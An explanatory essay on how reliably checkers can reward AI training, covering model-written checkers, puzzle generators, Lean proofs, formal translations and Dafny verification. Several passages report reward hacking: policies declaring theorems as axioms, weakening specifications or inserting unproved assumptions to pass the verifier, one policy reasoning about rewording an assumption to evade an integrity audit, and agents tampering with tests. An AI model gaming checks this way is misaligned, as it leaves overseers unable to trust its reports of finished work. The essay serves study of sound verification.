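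In one task, a model must write a method that locates damage in a plate from sensor readings. A checker from the ordinary agent accepted a placeholder program that always answers with the centre of the plate, because it only tested whether the answer was a valid location. The checker from Veritas rejected the placeholder because it simulated damage at three known points and required each answer to be within 3 centimetres of the true location.

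To measure reliability, the researchers compared the new checkers' verdicts with the official ones, after removing tasks and attempts on which the official checker seemed wrong. They used *Cohen's kappa*, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of verdicts that agree and pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. If both checkers accept half of the attempts, chance agreement is 50%, so actual agreement of 90% gives a κ of 0.8. A missing verdict counted as a mistake. With the same language model behind every system, the results were:

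| Benchmark | Type of task | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes to existing software | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science | Scientific computing | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Most of the errors were rejections of correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, the checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. They rejected 97% of attempts where the agent did nothing, and 89% of reference solutions that the researchers had damaged enough to fail the official tests. If real attempts were similar, Youden's index would be about 0.45 + 0.89 − 1 = 0.34, so a policy could still learn, but slowly. However, these errors aren't random. A checker that rejects a task's reference solution may reject every correct attempt at that task, and the policy would then learn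 nothing from it.

Official checkers tended to be too lenient. They gave full marks to a reference patch with a piece missing on 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, and to an agent that did nothing on 23 of 146 τ²-bench tasks. In the experiments with planted errors, wrongly accepting attempts did more lasting damage than wrongly rejecting them, so an overly strict checker may be safer for training than an overly lenient one.

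Giving the agent more information didn't always help. When the researchers removed the nine principles but kept the list of evidence and the library of rules, κ on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25. The agent wrote more checks, and these rejected correct attempts more often.

The Qwen Team found something similar with an AI evaluator that picked the best of up to four versions of a complete software project. The project's original tests determined which version was best. Improving the evaluator's instructions raised its success rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a longer, more detailed set lowered it to 59.6%. Earlier versions of the evaluator had sometimes repaired the code before judging it or made excuses for failed tests.

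A model trained to imitate the projects that this evaluator approved scored 23.5 on new projects, while one trained on the same number of randomly chosen projects scored 21.6. Training on all of the projects, about twice as many, gave a score of 24.8. The evaluator therefore helped in choosing examples, but using all of them helped more.

Neither result shows how well a model-written checker would work against a policy trained to pass it. The Qwen evaluator chose examples before training began, and the researchers constructed most of the attempts in *Veritas*, such as damaged reference solutions. Zhang and colleagues did not run tests inside a self-improvement loop, in which a system repeatedly changes itself and keeps the versions that pass. They leave that to future work.

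## Can a reasoning task be judged as exactly as a game?

If passing the check is all a task requires, further training can't make the checker less accurate. Chess works this way, and some reasoning tasks come close. The closest are computer-generated puzzles, formal proofs, and programs that come with a proof of correctness.

### Puzzles that come with their answers

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. One task is to spell a word backwards. The generator picks the word and reverses it, so the reference answer can be wrong only if the program has a bug.

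Some puzzles have many right answers, and for these a checker can apply the puzzle's rules instead of storing an answer. For example, if the task is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each once, a checker can accept 8/(3 − 8/3) by calculating its value and confirming that it uses each number once. Any expression that passes is a solution, just as any position that meets the definition of checkmate is a win.

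A generator can also make problems harder as the policy improves, much as AlphaZero's opponent improved along with it. In one experiment, a policy trained on reversing words, which started at three letters and grew longer each time the policy's performance passed 70%. It learned faster and ended up performing better than a policy that trained on words of all lengths from the start.

The policy still writes its answer as text, so the checker has to find the answer within it. Stojanovski and colleagues add a reward of 0.2 for correct formatting to the reward of 1 for a right answer. A larger problem is that the puzzle checker can't measure whether the skills carry over to other tasks, as developers hope they will. Few developers need a model that reverses words. Training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the MATH competition problems from 48.5%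 to 58.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B's rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%.

### What a proof kernel accepts

Formal proofs cover far more of mathematics. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem flip_and (P Q : Prop) :
    P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

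The first two lines state that for any statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then so is "Q and P". The third line is the proof. It takes a proof of P, named hp, and a proof of Q, named hq, and returns them in the opposite order.

The proof kernel checks that the third line constructs what the second line requires, which is a proof of Q followed by a proof of P. If the third line returned ⟨hp, hq⟩ instead, the kernel would reject it, because hp proves P and the proof of Q must come first. People usually write longer proofs with *tactics*, small programs that fill in the steps. The tactics still have to produce a full proof for the kernel to check, so a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted.

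A policy that guesses whether a statement is true will be right half the time, but in Lean it gets no reward without a proof. It could find a proof by luck, but the proof would still be valid. Two mistakes also can't cancel out to produce a passing answer, as they did in the hyperbola problem, because Lean's kernel checks every step.

Lean lets users declare *axioms*, statements that it accepts without proof, so a policy could get past the kernel by declaring the theorem an axiom. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was prevented in AlphaProof, which learned from Lean's verdicts. A separate run of Lean checks each finished proof and confirms that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The guarantee still assumes that the kernel has no bugs.

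### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, which somebody first had to translate from ordinary mathematical language. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof may have nothing to do with the original problem.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are a compact set.)

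- The faithful version states that the set has a point x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y in the set.
- Another version reverses the order and states that for every y there is an x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y). This is trivially true, because x can be the same point as y.
- A third version leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point. This makes it false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum.

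All three are well-formed Lean statements. If a developer used them for training, the second would make the reward trivial to earn and the third would make it impossible. The mistake in the third is easy to make because the English sentence doesn't mention the condition either. In a pilot study for the same paper, 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning in some way.

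Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations into Lean compile but are unfaithful, using 227 statements from university textbooks. They built an agent from GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and test its drafts in Lean. It produced 198 translations that *compiled*, meaning Lean accepted them as well-formed. Two language-model judges rejected 67 of these as unfaithful, and a majority of three human reviewers agreed with the judges on 54 of the 67. At least 27% of the translations that compiled were therefore unfaithful.

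One of these statements was that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library function for inverses has to return something even when a matrix has no inverse, so it returns the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. The translation was false because it left out the textbook's restriction to invertible matrices.

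Testing drafts in Lean produced many more good translations, but also many more bad ones. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. When it could test its drafts, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. Lean checks exactly whether a translation compiles, but not whether it keeps the original meaning. The agent could keep revising a draft until Lean reported no errors, and some of these repairs changed the meaning.

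Newer models seem to make far fewer of these mistakes. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled about 95% of the time. Two AI reviewers found errors in 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiled translations and 1.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's. The true rates may be higher, because the reviewers examined only translations that GPT-5.2 had already rejected, and one of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

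Mistranslated statements don't necessarily spoil training. AlphaProof's developers used a language model to turn about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements. Hubert and colleagues point out that each statement is a valid problem to prove or disprove, whether or not it matches the original. The kernel checks exactly whether a Lean statement has been proved, but the proof solves the original problem only if the translation is accurate.

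### A sound formal proof of a badly argued theorem

Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, a Lean proof of it doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 but the product is −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the theorem, which Lean accepted.

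Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a written paper and a Lean version. In one step, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, whereas the Lean version uses five. In another step, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. The researchers argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review because Lean checked a different argument, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

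A proof kernel can reward a policy for sound formal proofs, but it can't detect unsound reasoning in any English explanation the policy also writes.

### Specifications that cover every input

Programmers can also write a *specification*, a formal statement of what a program must guarantee, and prove that the program meets it. The programming language Dafny has a built-in *program verifier* that breaks the specification down into *proof obligations*, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one.

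*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches a list for a number x. It must return the first position where x occurs, or the length of the list if x isn't there. The program checks each position in turn, starting at 0. To prove that it works, the programmer adds a *loop invariant*, a fact that stays true throughout the search. Here the invariant is that x doesn't occur before the current position.

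1. At position 0 the invariant is true, because there is nothing before it.
2. If it is true at one position and the item there isn't x, it is still true at the next.
3. It is therefore true wherever the program stops, however long the list is.

This argument shows that the program works on every list, including lists far too long to test, while a test shows only that it works on one list.

But the verifier only proves what the specification asks for. Suppose a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in order:

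```dafny
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
```

The last line requires each item to be no larger than any later one. A program that replaces every item with 0 meets this requirement for every possible list, so the verifier would accept it. The missing condition is that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times:

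```dafny
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
```

With this line added, the program full of zeros fails. The specification still doesn't limit how long sorting may take, so a correct but very slow program would pass.

### Training against a program verifier

Ma and colleagues used program verifiers to reward a policy that writes both the code and its proof. Most early attempts fail, and a pass-or-fail reward would give all those failures the same score, so the researchers gave partial credit for the proof obligations that an attempt meets.

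They sort the obligations into five categories, such as the program's guarantees about its results (*postconditions*) and safety checks like staying within the bounds of a list. For each category, they calculate the share that the program meets, then take a weighted average of these shares. When the policy has to write the code, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety checks 0.5. Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety checks, and a program fails only one postcondition. Its score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.67. The number of obligations is fixed before the attempt, so the policy can't raise its score by adding easy ones.

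A program that passes completely gets a bonus of 2. But the verifier also accepts a program if the policy has weakened the specification, or has inserted an instruction to assume the very thing it was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues therefore run an *integrity audit* on every submission and let it overrule the verifier:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Passes the verifier and the audit | 2 to 3 |
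| Honest attempt that proves only part | 0 to 1 |
| Passes only because it changed the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

The audit imposes penalties as well as cancelling the bonus, because a dishonest program could otherwise keep the partial credit for every obligation and score higher than most honest attempts. In one case, the specification was impossible to meet. The policy inferred this and added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier then reported that everything was proved. After the audit penalised it, the policy reasoned about whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

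One part of the audit compares the submitted specification with the original, so it can detect any change. The other part is weaker because it searches for a list of forbidden instructions and could miss one that isn't on the list. Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench, a set of Dafny programs, failed the audit, depending on the model. After training, the rate fell almost to zero for the largest model, but it was measured by the same audit and so excludes any violations the audit missed.

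The largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 66.1% of 124 new DafnyBench tasks before training and 93.5% afterwards. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise matching settings, it reached only 71.0%. Both trained results come from whichever version of the policy scored best on those same 124 tasks, so they are probably a little too high, but they differ by 28 tasks. When the code was given and the policy only had to write the proof, the two rewards gave similar results, 76.7% and 75.2%.

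Partial credit worked much better here than it did for Li and colleagues, who rewarded the fraction of tests passed. The weights may be part of the reason. According to Ma and colleagues, equal weights would have given a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition about as much credit as one that proved the postcondition in a simple case. Their policy could also read the verifier's messages and revise its program over up to 20 turns. A second model, trained only to write proofs, raised the final score by completing some of the policy's unfinished proofs. Without it, the policy reached 88.7%.

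In another experiment, the policy had to fix real Python projects and also write a small, separate program that captured the required behaviour, with a proof. The verifier checked only the small program, so a valid proof did not show that the project was fixed. After training, the proof succeeded in up to 89.9% of attempts, but the fix passed the project's hidden tests in at most 72.5%.

### Does program execution belong on the list?

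*Proof-Carrying Cognition* defines a good verifier as one that is sound, needs few resources to run, and is hard to fool even for a policy trained against it. The paper claims that only proof kernels, program execution and game rules meet this standard today, and that human raters and language-model judges all fail when a policy is optimized against them strongly enough.

The paper's own experiments show why program execution may not belong on this list. In one, the task is to reproduce a hidden four-step calculation, and a candidate's score is the share of eight inputs on which it gives the right output. When execution chose the best of 2,048 candidates, the average score was 0.83. When a simple learned judge chose, it was 0.10, lower than when the judge had fewer candidates to choose from. Execution could not have failed this way, because the paper defines success as matching the same eight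 outputs that execution checks.

The paper also treats unit tests as the true standard on HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, although Liu and colleagues found that the original tests accepted many wrong programs. Running a program shows exactly what it does on the inputs tried. Execution is therefore an exact judge when the task is to predict what a given program will print, but it gives only evidence when the task is to write a program that works on every input. It may also be unreliable during training, since a coding agent can tamper with the tests or memorise their results.

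The other entries need conditions too. A proof kernel needs a fixed statement and a limit on new axioms, and game rules need a program that applies them correctly. Program verifiers and puzzle generators could join the list on similar terms. It would be more accurate to list the exact question that each checker answers:

| Checker | Question it can answer exactly |
|---|---|
| Game rules | Who won this game? |
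| Puzzle rules | Does this answer solve this puzzle? |
| Proof kernel | Does this proof establish this formal statement? |
| Program verifier, if it accepts | Does this program meet this specification on every input? |
| Program execution | What does this program do on these inputs? |

### What Rice's theorem rules out

The Qwen Team cited Rice's theorem as a limit on checkers. By this theorem, no checker can be right about every program when it tests for a behaviour that some programs have and others don't, such as sorting every list correctly.

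The proof relies on an older result, that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Suppose a perfect checker for sorting programs existed. To find out whether some program M stops, one could write a new program that runs M and then sorts the list it is given. The new program sorts correctly only if M stops, so the checker's verdict would show whether M stops. No procedure can do that for every M, so the perfect checker can't exist.

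The theorem still allows someone to prove that a particular program is correct. It also allows a checker that never accepts a wrong program, as long as the checker sometimes rejects a right one or fails to reach a verdict. Dafny's verifier is designed this way. The theorem doesn't apply to checking a finished proof, which is mechanical. A developer can therefore require the policy to supply a proof with its program, and reject any program whose proof is missing or incomplete.

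The drawback is that correct programs sometimes fail. In 165 of 1,589 test attempts (about 10%) in the study by Ma and colleagues, the verifier rejected the policy's program but accepted the same code after the second model rewrote the proof. In those attempts, the code met its specification and only the proof was inadequate. A Dafny program also failed if the verifier did not finish checking it within 30 seconds.

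Bastounis and colleagues similarly argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing when translating it is, in general, even harder than determining whether programs stop. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works in every case, but it doesn't show how often a translator will make mistakes on ordinary problems. The reviewers found only one error among GPT-6 Astra's rejected translations of textbook statements.
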